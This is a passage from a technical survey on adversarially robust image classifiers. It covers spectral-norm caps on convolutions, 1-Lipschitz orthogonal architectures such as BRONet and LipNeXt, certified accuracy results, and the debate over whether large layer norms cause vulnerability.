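Some of the apparent tightening also comes only from scale. When we rescaled the two-layer network in the background section, every margin fell by a factor of 6 and every prediction stayed the same. If κ also falls by a factor of 6, so that ε/κ becomes 6, the bracket drops from 330 to 13. That is a factor of about 25, which more than makes up for the smaller margins, so the bound improves although the network is no more robust. With such capacity terms, the bounds for normalised AlexNets were tighter by a factor of about 100 after ordinary training and 100,000 after adversarial training, and it's hard to know how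 much of the second figure reflects a real improvement.

The capacity term is larger for PGD because each step starts where the last one ended, so a change in an early step affects later gradients. These effects add up as a geometric series with ratio (2α/κ) · P · S, where α is the step size. The sum stays bounded for any number of steps if the ratio is below 1, but grows exponentially with the number of steps if the ratio is above 1.

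A third theorem covers Wasserstein training, which sets no fixed limit on the perturbation's size. Instead, the attacker maximises the loss minus a penalty, (ρ/2)‖δ‖₂², that grows with that size. The theorem requires ρ to be larger than P · S, which also ensures that gradient methods can find the best perturbation.

The assumption about κ is hard to check. Farnia and colleagues plotted gradient lengths on training images and found no build-up near zero in normalised networks. But the theorem requires the minimum length to hold for every label at every point within ε of any possible image, which a plot of training images can't establish. Under cross-entropy, the gradient is close to zero for images that the network classifies very confidently, and an unconstrained network tends to classify many images that way.

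In practice, such bounds are far too large to predict an error rate. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023) extends the clean bound to a wider range of attacks and architectures, but its values for VGG networks on CIFAR-10 are above 10⁹, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. It describes the size of norm-based bounds as an open problem even without an attacker. The theory therefore gives a reason to try lowering the norms, but experiments must determine how far to lower them.

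### Capping the norm of a convolution

We have to know a layer's spectral norm before we can cap it, but the matrix for a whole convolution is enormous. A layer that turns a 32 by 32 colour image into 64 channels of the same size has a matrix with 65,536 rows and 3,072 columns, or about 201 million entries, although its 3 by 3 filters contain only 1,728 weights.

Power iteration only multiplies vectors by W and its transpose, Wᵀ, and Farnia and colleagues do both without building the matrix. They use ordinary convolution to multiply by W and transposed convolution, which standard software provides, to multiply by Wᵀ. The stored vector has the shape of the layer's input. Otherwise, power iteration runs as it does for a dense layer, with one round per weight update.

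The method then replaces W by

W / max(1, σ(W)/β),

where β is the cap. If β is 1.6, a layer with norm 4 has its weights divided by 2.5, and a layer with norm 1.2 stays as it is. Miyato and colleagues had instead forced every norm to equal the chosen value. The looser rule led to faster training in supervised tasks.

The norm also depends on the stride, which is how far the filter moves at each step, and on the padding at the ends of the signal. For example, a filter with weights (1, 1) can slide over a signal of four numbers. With a stride of 1 and a signal that wraps round at the end, the filter has four positions and the norm of the operation is 2. Without the wrap-around, it has three positions and the norm is 1.85. With a stride of 2, it has two positions that do not overlap, and the norm is 1.41. The filter itself, treated as a 1 by 2 matrix, has a norm of 1.41 in all three cases. Sedghi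 and colleagues earlier computed every singular value of a convolution, but only for a stride of 1 and one type of padding. Power iteration handles any combination of stride and padding, because the convolution and transposed convolution routines it uses take both as settings.

Miyato and colleagues normalised the filter's own matrix, which ignores that a filter uses the same pixel in several positions. Farnia and colleagues compared the two methods on AlexNet with PGD training and β = 1.6. Under the older method, the filters' norms were 1.60 as intended, but the two convolutions had norms of 7.72 and 7.45, so together they could stretch an image by a factor of up to 57.5. Under the new method, the limit was 2.56. The older method reached 100% accuracy on attacked training images and 55% on attacked validation images, while the new method reached 92% and 60%. The new method took between 2%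 less and 11% more time than the older one.

Power iteration approaches the true norm from below, so the true norm can be slightly above the cap. Araujo (2021), in *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices*, derives an upper bound instead. With a stride of 1, the matrix of a convolution is Toeplitz, meaning that it repeats the same few weights along its diagonals. The filter's weights are the coefficients of a trigonometric polynomial whose largest absolute value bounds the norm. For the filter (1, 1), the polynomial is 1 + e^{iω}, so the bound is 2. This is exact if the signal wraps round and slightly too high if it doesn't. With many channels, the bound combines the polynomials of all the filters.

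### Forty-two comparisons

Farnia and colleagues trained networks with 42 combinations of dataset, architecture and training method, each with and without spectral normalisation. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The architectures ranged from networks with one or two hidden layers of 512 units to AlexNet, Inception and a ResNet. They used either ordinary training or adversarial training with the fast gradient method, PGD (15 steps of size 2ε/15) or the Wasserstein attack. For each combination, they tried four to six values of β and kept the one with the highest accuracy on 500 validation images.

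The table shows selected results as percentage accuracies. Rows for ordinary training show accuracy on clean images, and all other rows show accuracy on images perturbed by the attack used to train the network.

| Data and network | Training | Train, no cap | Test, no cap | Train, with cap | Test, with cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | Ordinary | 100 | 79 | 100 | 79 |
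| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | Fast gradient, l2 | 98 | 54 | 93 | 63 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | Fast gradient, l-infinity | 100 | 51 | 67 | 56 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | PGD, l2 | 99 | 50 | 92 | 62 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | PGD, l-infinity | 99 | 44 | 86 | 54 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | Wasserstein | 100 | 61 | 76 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception | Ordinary | 100 | 85 | 100 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception | PGD, l2 | 99 | 53 | 100 | 58 |
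| CIFAR-10, Inception | PGD, l-infinity | 98 | 48 | 62 | 56 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Ordinary | 100 | 80 | 100 | 83 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | PGD, l2 | 99 | 49 | 100 | 55 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | PGD, l-infinity | 98 | 44 | 72 | 53 |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | Ordinary | 99 | 51 | 79 | 56 |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | PGD, l2 | 93 | 35 | 66 | 48 |
| SVHN, AlexNet | PGD, l2 | 100 | 78 | 85 | 81 |
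| MNIST, one hidden layer | Fast gradient, l2 | 88 | 88 | 100 | 96 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | PGD, l2 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 96 |

For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the cap left clean accuracy after ordinary training at 79%. It raised accuracy under l2 attack by 9 points with fast gradient training, about 11 with PGD and 4 with Wasserstein training. (The rounded entries for PGD differ by 12.)

With spectral normalisation, test accuracy rose in 31 of the 42 combinations and stayed the same, to the nearest percentage point, in the other 11. The 20 adversarial training runs on CIFAR-10 gained 8 points on average, and the three on SVHN gained between 1 and 7. Most of the ties were either on MNIST, where several networks already withstood 96 or 97% of the attacks, or in ordinary training. An AlexNet with ELU activations gained nothing on CIFAR-10 under Wasserstein training.

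No combination did worse with the cap. This is less surprising given that the candidate values of β included infinity, which means no cap, and that infinity was selected on validation in three of the ordinary runs.

If the cap works by preventing overfitting, training accuracy should fall while test accuracy rises. The l-infinity rows fit this well. For Inception with PGD, the gap between training and test accuracy shrank from 50 points to 6. But the same network reached 100% training accuracy with the cap under l2 PGD and still gained 5 points on test images. On MNIST, the network with one hidden layer gained 8 points under the fast gradient method because it fitted the training attacks better, at 100% instead of 88%. Training accuracy rose in nine of the 32 adversarial runs. In some of these, the cap seems to have made training easier, which the bound doesn't cover.

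Farnia and colleagues also compared the cap with other regularisers on AlexNet with PGD training. The table gives percentage accuracy on attacked images.

| Regulariser | Training | Validation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 48 |
| Spectral normalisation | 92 | 60 |
| Weight decay | 84 | 55 |
| Batch normalisation | 100 | 54 |
| Dropout | 99 | 52 |

The comparison is somewhat biased towards spectral normalisation, because its strength was chosen from several values using validation accuracy, while weight decay and dropout are each reported at one setting. With 500 validation images, an accuracy near 60% also has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Spectral normalisation's 5-point lead over untuned weight decay, a far simpler method, is therefore modest evidence that the spectral norm in particular is the right thing to limit.

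Spectral normalisation made AlexNets trained without adversarial examples more robust to all three kinds of attack, in line with the results on constrained networks in the previous section. Adversarial training alone improved robustness more than spectral normalisation alone, and combining the two improved it most.

The cap added proportionally less to training time when the attack was slower, because estimating the norms takes about the same time at each update whatever the attack. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, 40 passes through the data took 24% longer with the cap in ordinary training (283 seconds instead of 229), 14% longer with the fast gradient method and 5% longer with PGD. The ResNet took 73% longer in ordinary training and 10% longer with l2 PGD. The largest increase was 84%, for a small MNIST network that took 31 seconds instead of 17. Inception with PGD took almost 40% less time with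 the cap. Since the cap only adds computation, something else must have differed between those runs.

### How strong the attacks were

Every adversarially trained network was tested against the same attack used to train it. This matters most for the one-step fast gradient method, so the rise from 54% to 63% under that attack is weaker evidence of robustness than the rise from 50% to 62% under PGD.

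PGD with 15 steps is still a weak test compared with AutoAttack, which appeared two years later and would probably lower all the figures. The gains from spectral normalisation might well remain, though. Networks without it are more likely to produce the very large scores that weaken attacks based on cross-entropy, so a stronger attack could even widen the difference.

The Wasserstein results have the opposite problem, because some of the 4-point gain may come from a weaker attack. The attacker stops when the gradient of the loss equals ρ times the perturbation, so the perturbation's length is the gradient's length divided by ρ. A network with smaller norms usually has smaller gradients and so faces smaller perturbations. The networks with and without the cap therefore did not face the same perturbation budget.

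Farnia and colleagues used an l2 budget of 2.44 on CIFAR-10, which they set at 5% of the average length of an image, so that average was about 48.8. A completely white CIFAR-10 image has length 55.4 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a typical photograph has only about half that, so they must have rescaled the images first. Their budget is therefore on a different scale from the l2 distance of 1.74 that an l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows, and the two can't be compared directly.

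A common way to normalise an image is to subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation, which gives every image a length of √d, where d is the number of pixel values. For images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels that is 48.5, close to the average here. The pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image usually have a standard deviation of about 0.2 to 0.25, so under this assumption the budget would be about 0.5 or 0.6 on the original scale, close to the l2 budget of 0.5 now common for CIFAR-10. If Farnia and colleagues had only multiplied the pixel values by a constant, it would be about 1.4. In the published version of 2019 they add that the l-infinity budget was 0.1, but this does not settle which scaling they used. Without the exact scaling, nobody should compare these accuracies with modern ones.

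The baseline is another reason for caution. The tables compare networks at the end of training, when those without spectral normalisation had overfitted badly. Simply stopping their training earlier might have closed some of the gap. The main runs also left out batch normalisation, weight decay and dropout, because the theory gives no reason to use them. Modern adversarial training usually includes at least the first two, so gains over an unregularised network may not carry over. Batch normalisation in particular can undo a limit on the weights.

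### Why a cap might add to adversarial training

Adversarial training already controls a kind of spectral norm. In 2020, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann proved that one form of adversarial training, in which PGD searches for the perturbation that changes the scores most, is equivalent to penalising a data-dependent operator norm. An operator norm generalises the spectral norm to other ways of measuring length. This one is data-dependent because it measures the network's behaviour around each training image, so the penalty applies to something close to the local Lipschitz constant. Spectral normalisation instead limits the weights of each layer directly.

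Their result suggests why spectral normalisation and adversarial training might complement each other. Adversarial training makes the network's output less sensitive to small changes in the training images, but an overfitted network can still be sensitive to small changes in other images. Capping the layers' norms limits this sensitivity for all images, including test images, though only loosely. This would explain why the cap lowered training accuracy and raised test accuracy in many runs, but neither paper tested the explanation directly.

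Araujo returned to the combination in 2021, replacing the cap with a penalty based on the Toeplitz bound. Araujo tested wide residual networks, some of them adversarially trained, against l2 and l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then extended the experiments to ImageNet, and reports that the penalty improved robustness. This supports the general idea on larger networks but does not replicate the 2018 experiments, because Araujo controlled a different quantity in a different way.

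The 2018 results don't include clean accuracy for the adversarially trained networks or accuracy by class, both of which matter for robust fairness. The tables give clean accuracy only for ordinary training, where the cap never lowered it and raised it by up to 5 points. With adversarial training, a gain under attack could have come with either a gain or a loss on unperturbed images. A 12-point gain in average robust accuracy could also have come mostly from classes that were already hard to attack. The bound doesn't distinguish between classes either, because it concerns the error averaged over all images. A later PAC-Bayes bound on the worst class's error motivates the confusion-matrix penalty.

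## Networks built to a fixed Lipschitz bound

The caps in the previous section improved accuracy under attack but gave only weak guarantees. A cap of 1.6 on each of five layers lets a network enlarge a perturbation up to 10.5 times, so its certified radii are small unless its margins are very large. Other researchers build 1-Lipschitz networks, whose Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1, and train them for large margins.

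### Why a cap of 1 is not enough

Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm makes every layer 1-Lipschitz, but it also tends to shrink the signal. The largest singular value becomes 1 and the others are usually smaller. In a large square matrix of random numbers, the largest singular value is about twice the typical one, so the normalised layer roughly halves the length of a typical vector. Ten such layers shrink it by a factor of about 1,000. Gradients shrink in the same way during backpropagation, which slows the training of the early layers.

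The fading also makes the bound loose. If the network's steepest slope is 0.01, a certificate computed with a bound of 1 gives a radius 100 times smaller than the margin justifies.

An orthogonal matrix has all its singular values equal to 1, so it preserves the length of every vector. The product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the product bound is exact for orthogonal linear layers. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs must discard some directions, but if its rows are orthonormal, it preserves length in the rest.

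ReLU can still shrink the signal between orthogonal layers. Suppose a network should compute the absolute value |x|, which is 1-Lipschitz. A first layer of norm 1 maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2). ReLU keeps only the positive entry, |x|/√2, and a last layer with weights (1/√2, 1/√2), also of norm 1, returns |x|/2, which has half the correct slope. MaxMin instead puts the larger number of each pair first, which gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a last layer with weights (1/√2, −1/√2) returns |x|.

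Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved that norm-constrained ReLU networks cannot represent |x| without losing gradient length, and that networks with GroupSort, which sorts activations in groups of any fixed size, can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that the second proof uses l-infinity norms and does not carry over directly to the l2 norms used for certification. They also report a 2025 proof that ReLU is enough if the network has suitable skip connections. For example, x − 2·ReLU(x) equals −|x|, whose slope has magnitude 1 everywhere except at zero.

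### An orthogonal convolution, step by step

An ordinary training step moves an orthogonal matrix away from orthogonality. Parseval training pulls it back slightly each time, so the matrix only stays close. Many later designs let training adjust an unconstrained matrix V and compute an orthogonal W from it. The block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer, introduced by Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, uses

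W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. The product V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ picks out the part of a vector that lies along V's columns. Subtracting that part once would remove it, and subtracting it twice reverses it, so W acts like a mirror and changes no lengths. If V is the single column (1, 2), then VᵀV = 5 and

W = [0.6 −0.8; −0.8 −0.6].

This W sends (1, 2) to (−1, −2) and leaves (2, −1) unchanged. Any other non-zero column also gives a reflection, so training can change V freely. V must have fewer columns than rows, because an invertible square V always gives W = −I.

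For a convolution, the filter's own matrix is again the wrong one to constrain, so the BRO layer works with frequencies instead. A Fourier transform rewrites each channel as a sum of waves. If a convolution wraps round at the edges, it treats each frequency separately and multiplies the channel values there by one small matrix. The layer therefore takes these steps:

1. Pad the image and the filter V with zeros to the same size, slightly larger than the image.
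2. Apply the Fourier transform to every channel of both.
3. At each frequency, compute W from V's values with the formula above (using the conjugate transpose, since the values are complex) and multiply the image's channel values by W.
4. Transform back and trim the padding.

Each W preserves the norm of its input, and so does the Fourier transform, up to a constant that the inverse transform removes. The whole convolution is therefore orthogonal, although trimming the padding can slightly reduce the output's norm.

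In a simple example, an image has two pixels and two channels. The channels hold (a, b) and (p, q), and V holds (1, 0) and (0, 1). The Fourier transform of a pair is its sum and its difference, so V becomes (1, 1) at one frequency and (1, −1) at the other. The formula gives the matrices [0 −1; −1 0] and [0 1; 1 0]. Without padding, the output channels are (−q, −p) and (−b, −a). The layer swaps the channels, moves each value to the neighbouring pixel and changes its sign, which leaves the sum of the squares unchanged.

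BRO layers need no iterative approximation, unlike the older skew orthogonal convolution, which truncates an infinite series and can leave the layer's Lipschitz constant slightly above 1. But a single BRO layer can produce only block reflections, not every orthogonal matrix, so the network relies on stacking layers to get a wider range of transformations.

The network in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has no convolutions. The design is based on the fact that a small filter on a single channel preserves length only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. Each LipNeXt block multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one pixel in four directions, and undoes the multiplication. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.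 Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

LipNeXt keeps its matrices orthogonal in a different way. Each update multiplies a weight matrix by a small rotation, which a few terms of a series approximate well. Once per pass through the data, the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error. This takes little enough computation to train networks with 2 billion parameters. Orthogonal convolutions now take less computation too, and those in *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library, are only about 10% slower than unconstrained ones on benchmarks the size of ImageNet.

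### Certifying an image in one pass

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives an image a score of 1.10 for "lorry", 0.65 for "car" and less for everything else. The margin is 0.45, so the certified radius is 0.45/√2, or about 0.32. Computing this radius takes one forward pass and no attack or search. In use, the true class is unknown, so the margin is the gap between the two highest scores. The certificate guarantees that the prediction will not change within the radius, whether or not the prediction is correct.

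Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. The usual l2 radii are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42), which require margins of about 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60. If the image does show a lorry, it counts towards certified accuracy at 36/255 and 72/255 but not at 108/255. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

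Brau and colleagues use one CIFAR-10 image to show that a large margin does not by itself make a classification robust. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 on the image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24 for the same image.

The guarantee also depends on correct software. If a program underestimates L, as power iteration can, it overstates every radius. Brau and colleagues describe how flaws in one certifier led it to certify 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust at radius 1.58, although attacks within that distance succeeded on many of them. LipNeXt trains in low-precision arithmetic, so rounding could push its true constant slightly above 1.

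### Training for larger margins

A 1-Lipschitz network can have correct certificates that are all close to zero, so the loss has to reward margins. A common choice is

t · cross-entropy((F(x) − m·e_y)/t, y),

where F(x) is the list of scores, y is the true class and e_y is 1 for that class and 0 for the others. The offset m lowers the true class's score during training, much as Lipschitz-margin training raises the scores of the wrong classes. With m = √2·ε, an image that the network only just certifies at radius ε has no margin left in the loss.

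The temperature t determines which images the training concentrates on. With two classes and no offset, the loss pushes an image's margin up with strength 1/(1 + e^(margin/t)). At t = 1, the strength is 0.40 for a correctly classified image with margin 0.4 and 0.60 for a misclassified one with margin −0.4, so much of the training goes into enlarging margins that are already positive. At t = 0.1, the strengths are 0.02 and 0.98, and training concentrates on correcting mistakes. A higher temperature therefore tends to raise certified accuracy at large radii and lower clean accuracy.

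Lai and colleagues add a factor that reduces the loss on images whose margins are already large. In a test on CIFAR-100, this raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.284.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table gives percentage accuracies for BRONet, the network that Lai and colleagues built from BRO layers, and for LipNeXt. The extra data are images generated by diffusion models to resemble the training set.

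| Data and network | Parameters | Extra data | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
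| CIFAR-100, BRONet | 68 million | No | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100, BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| ImageNet, BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| ImageNet, BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
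| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

Hu and colleagues trained a separate 2-billion-parameter network for an l2 radius of 1 on ImageNet. It certified 22.4% of images and had a clean accuracy of 41.0%. The earlier network they compared it with certified 14.2% and had a clean accuracy of 18.8%.

Extra data helped about as much as new architectures. On CIFAR-10, 4 million generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 108/255 by 12 points. On ImageNet, BRONet with 2 million generated images came within half a point of a LipNeXt that had 23 times as many parameters but no extra data. Each added image helps less as the training set grows, though. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy.

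Two older designs still certify more CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 108/255 without extra training data. Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL), from 2022, certified 49.0% and SLL, from 2023, certified 47.1%, but their clean accuracies were only 71.6% and 73.3%. All these figures are averages over classes.

They are also of little use for comparing these networks with adversarially trained ones, because both papers compare their networks mainly with other certified ones. Most published figures for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks use an l-infinity budget of 8/255, which allows changes with an l2 length of up to about four times the largest radius in the table. An l2 radius of 108/255 covers l-infinity changes of only about 2/255. Brau and colleagues quote 74% robust accuracy for the best adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, but they do not give a norm or budget, so that figure cannot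 be compared with the table either. A fair comparison would attack an adversarially trained network at the same l2 radii, although it would still compare an upper bound on robust accuracy, from the attack, with a lower bound, from the certificate.

### Whether the bound costs clean accuracy

1-Lipschitz networks usually classify fewer clean images correctly than unconstrained ones. Without extra data, LipNeXt reaches 85.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.6% for the ordinarily trained network in the 2017 Parseval tests. On ImageNet it reaches 57.0%, whereas a standard ResNet50 reaches about 76%. Researchers disagree about how much of the gap the Lipschitz bound itself causes.

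Lai and colleagues argue that a small Lipschitz constant limits what a network can fit. Their theorem says that, with high probability,

training margin loss ≥ error on new images − 2R − a small term,

where R measures how well networks of that kind can fit random labels. They bound R by L times the average length of an image, divided by the required margin, and conclude that a low L keeps the training loss high. The theorem is weaker than that. It is the usual bound on the gap between training and test error, rearranged, and it says that the training loss cannot be far below the error on new images. That would also hold for a network with no errors at all.

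The distance between images of different classes sets a firmer limit on margins. If any classifier, however large, correctly labels two images from different classes that are a distance D apart, their certified radii can add up to at most D, because no point can have both labels.

A stronger reason to expect a cost comes from Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*. They consider n random points on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, each with a random label of 1 or −1. They conjecture that any two-layer network with k neurons that fits all the labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

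√(n/k).

About n/d neurons are enough to fit the labels of n training examples with d input dimensions, but the network's Lipschitz constant is then around √d. Keeping the Lipschitz constant at a fixed size takes about n neurons, d times as many. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 (n = 50,000 and d = 3,072), ignoring constant factors, that means 16 neurons with a Lipschitz constant of 55, or 50,000 neurons with a Lipschitz constant near 1.

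A network with n neurons is enough, because each training point x_i can have its own neuron, 10·ReLU(x_i · x − 0.9), which equals 1 at x_i and 0 at all the other training points. In high dimensions no two of these neurons are active at once, so the whole network is 10-Lipschitz.

Bubeck and colleagues proved the lower bound only in special cases, such as when n is close to d, or with the Lipschitz constant replaced by an upper bound based on the spectral norm of the weights. In 2021 Bubeck and Sellke proved a more general version for noisy labels, stated in terms of parameters instead of neurons. Real images are not random points on a sphere, so the numbers for CIFAR-10 are only an illustration. The law allows a robust fit, but only with a much larger network.

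Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argue that the bound does not limit classification. Rescaling can make any network 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions. They prove that if two classes are some positive distance apart, a 1-Lipschitz network can separate them without error. The network can score each point by its distance from the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving a point by δ changes that distance by at most δ, so the score is 1-Lipschitz however jagged the boundary is. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels.

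Béthune and colleagues blame the loss for the low accuracies in earlier work. Many programs leave its temperature at 1, which is too high when the slope of the scores cannot exceed 1. With a well-chosen loss setting, a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. Lowering the temperature brings accuracy on the training set closer to its maximum, but the network then needs more training images to do equally well on new ones. As the temperature rises, training maximises the average margin instead, which they show can leave the error close to 50% even when the classes do not overlap.

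These arguments are compatible, because fitting labels is easier than fitting them with a margin. The random-label result shows that the bound allows very complicated boundaries, but doesn't guarantee any distance between the images and those boundaries. The law of robustness fixes the labels at 1 and −1, which in effect fixes the margin, and limits how small L can be.

The recent results support Béthune and colleagues on the importance of the loss. The two largest LipNeXt networks for ImageNet had the same architecture and bound, but training for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255 lowered clean accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0%. On CIFAR-10, extra data and a larger network raised LipNeXt's clean accuracy to 92.7% with L still at 1, so the bound cannot account for most of the original gap. This improvement is also consistent with the idea that robust networks have to be larger. On ImageNet, a gap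 of about 19 points remains even at the smaller radius. Béthune and colleagues' theorem shows that an accurate 1-Lipschitz network can exist for well-separated classes, but not that training will find one that also works on new images.

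## Evidence that large layer norms do not cause vulnerability

The certified networks in the previous section are robust partly because their layers have small norms. It doesn't follow that a network with large layer norms must be easy to fool. Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, argue that shrinking the norms of convolutional layers may be neither necessary for robustness nor an effective way to get it. (The norms in this dispute are those of weight matrices, not of the confusion matrix.)

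### From large norms to changed predictions

The belief that large norms are harmful rests on a chain of steps:

1. Large layer norms give the network a large global Lipschitz constant.
2. A large global constant means large local constants around the images.
3. Where the local constant is large, a small perturbation changes the scores enough to change the prediction.

Liang and Huang attack the first two steps. Their counterexample to step 1 is a network whose layers act on different coordinates. Take

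W₁ = [1000 0; 0 0] and W₂ = [0 0; 0 1000],

with ReLU between them and no biases. The input (0.5, 0.8) becomes (500, 0) after the first layer and (0, 0) after the second. Every other input also ends at (0, 0), so the Lipschitz constant is 0, although each layer has norm 1,000 and the product bound is a million.

A network that always outputs zero is useless as a classifier, but it becomes usable if both layers also pass on a third coordinate with weight 1. The output is then (0, 0, ReLU(x₃)), which depends on the input and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, while the product bound is still a million.

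Step 2 fails because a network can be steep in places where there are no images. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives a simple example with two training points of different classes, one at 0 and the other at 1. A function that jumps from one class to the other at 0.5 has no finite Lipschitz constant, yet no perturbation shorter than 0.5 changes its output at either training point.

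Liang and Huang extend this idea to neural networks. A large enough network can match, to within 0.1, a network that is robust on all images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. With the same tolerance, it can also output −1.1 when every pixel value is between 2 and 3, and 0.1 when every value is between 3.001 and 4. Its output must then rise by at least 1 between pixel values of 3 and 3.001, so its Lipschitz constant for l-infinity distances is at least 1,000. A narrower gap would make the constant larger. No valid image has such pixel values, so the steep region does not help an attacker.

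Roth and colleagues, whose work linked adversarial training to operator norms, expect an ideal robust classifier to be nearly constant within each class and to change sharply between classes. A penalty on the layers' norms would then have most of its effect in the empty space between classes. They instead propose penalising the spectral norm of the network's local matrix at each training image. Power iteration can estimate this norm by passing a vector forwards and backwards through the network, which takes about as much computation as PGD adversarial training. They also found that adversarial perturbations line up with the top singular directions of the local matrix, and that adversarial training lowers its singular values. On this account, the spectral norms that matter for robustness are those of the whole network near the data, rather than those of individual layers.

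### Why local Lipschitzness is enough

A prediction stays the same within distance ε of an image if no class score changes by as much as half the margin, which is the gap between the two highest scores at that image. This condition does not restrict how the network behaves further away.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) uses this fact to prove that accuracy and robustness are compatible when classes are far enough apart. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and each class's score is minus the distance from the input to the nearest image of that class, divided by r. An image of a cat then scores 0 for "cat" and −2 or less for every other class. Moving the image by less than r changes each distance by less than r, and so each score by less than 1. The cat score stays above −1 and every other score stays below −1, so the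 prediction does not change.

They then measured the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. For CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.212 between training images and 0.220 between a test image and a training image. An attack budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, requires a separation of only twice that, 0.062. For SVHN, the smallest distance between training images was 0.094, after removing three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257. For MNIST and a subset of ImageNet, the distances were also well above twice the usual budgets, apart from a few duplicates and noisy images in the ImageNet subset.

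Their score function uses the distance to every possible image of a class, and nobody knows all of those images. Liang and Huang add a proof that, under the same kind of separation, an ordinary neural network can reach 100% robust accuracy. Both results show that robust classifiers can exist, but not that they can be learned from data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists, and a learning algorithm can reach 100% clean accuracy on any of them. But every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%, because an attacker can change the feature that is easy to learn.

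The distance-based score changes by at most 1/r per unit of distance everywhere, not only near the images, so its global Lipschitz constant is small too. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer local control to global control. It also weakens Liang and Huang's argument that a small global constant limits what a network can fit. Their example is the function 1/x between 0.5 and 1, whose slope reaches −4, so no 1-Lipschitz function can fit it well. But a classifier only has to give the right class the highest score, and Béthune and colleagues pointed out that rescaling the scores can make any network 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions.

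Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues also estimated local Lipschitz constants in trained networks. For each test image, they searched within the perturbation budget for the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, then averaged the results. The table shows their figures for CIFAR-10, with accuracies in per cent. They measured robust accuracy using 10-step PGD at an l-infinity budget of 0.031. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images. The two regularisation methods penalise steep or strongly curved loss around each image.

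| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Local constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 93.8 | 0.0 | 425.7 |
| Locally linear regularisation | 91.4 | 22.1 | 94.7 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.7 | 21.3 | 28.5 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5 | 43.5 | 26.2 |
| TRADES, strongest setting | 84.5 | 48.6 | 13.1 |

The most robust network is also the flattest around the test images. But gradient regularisation and adversarial training reached similar local Lipschitz constants, and adversarial training gave twice the robust accuracy. A low local constant does not make a network robust if its margins are small, so step 3 of the chain is also incomplete. The ratio of margin to slope matters locally, as it does for a global certificate.

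### What happened when the norms shrank

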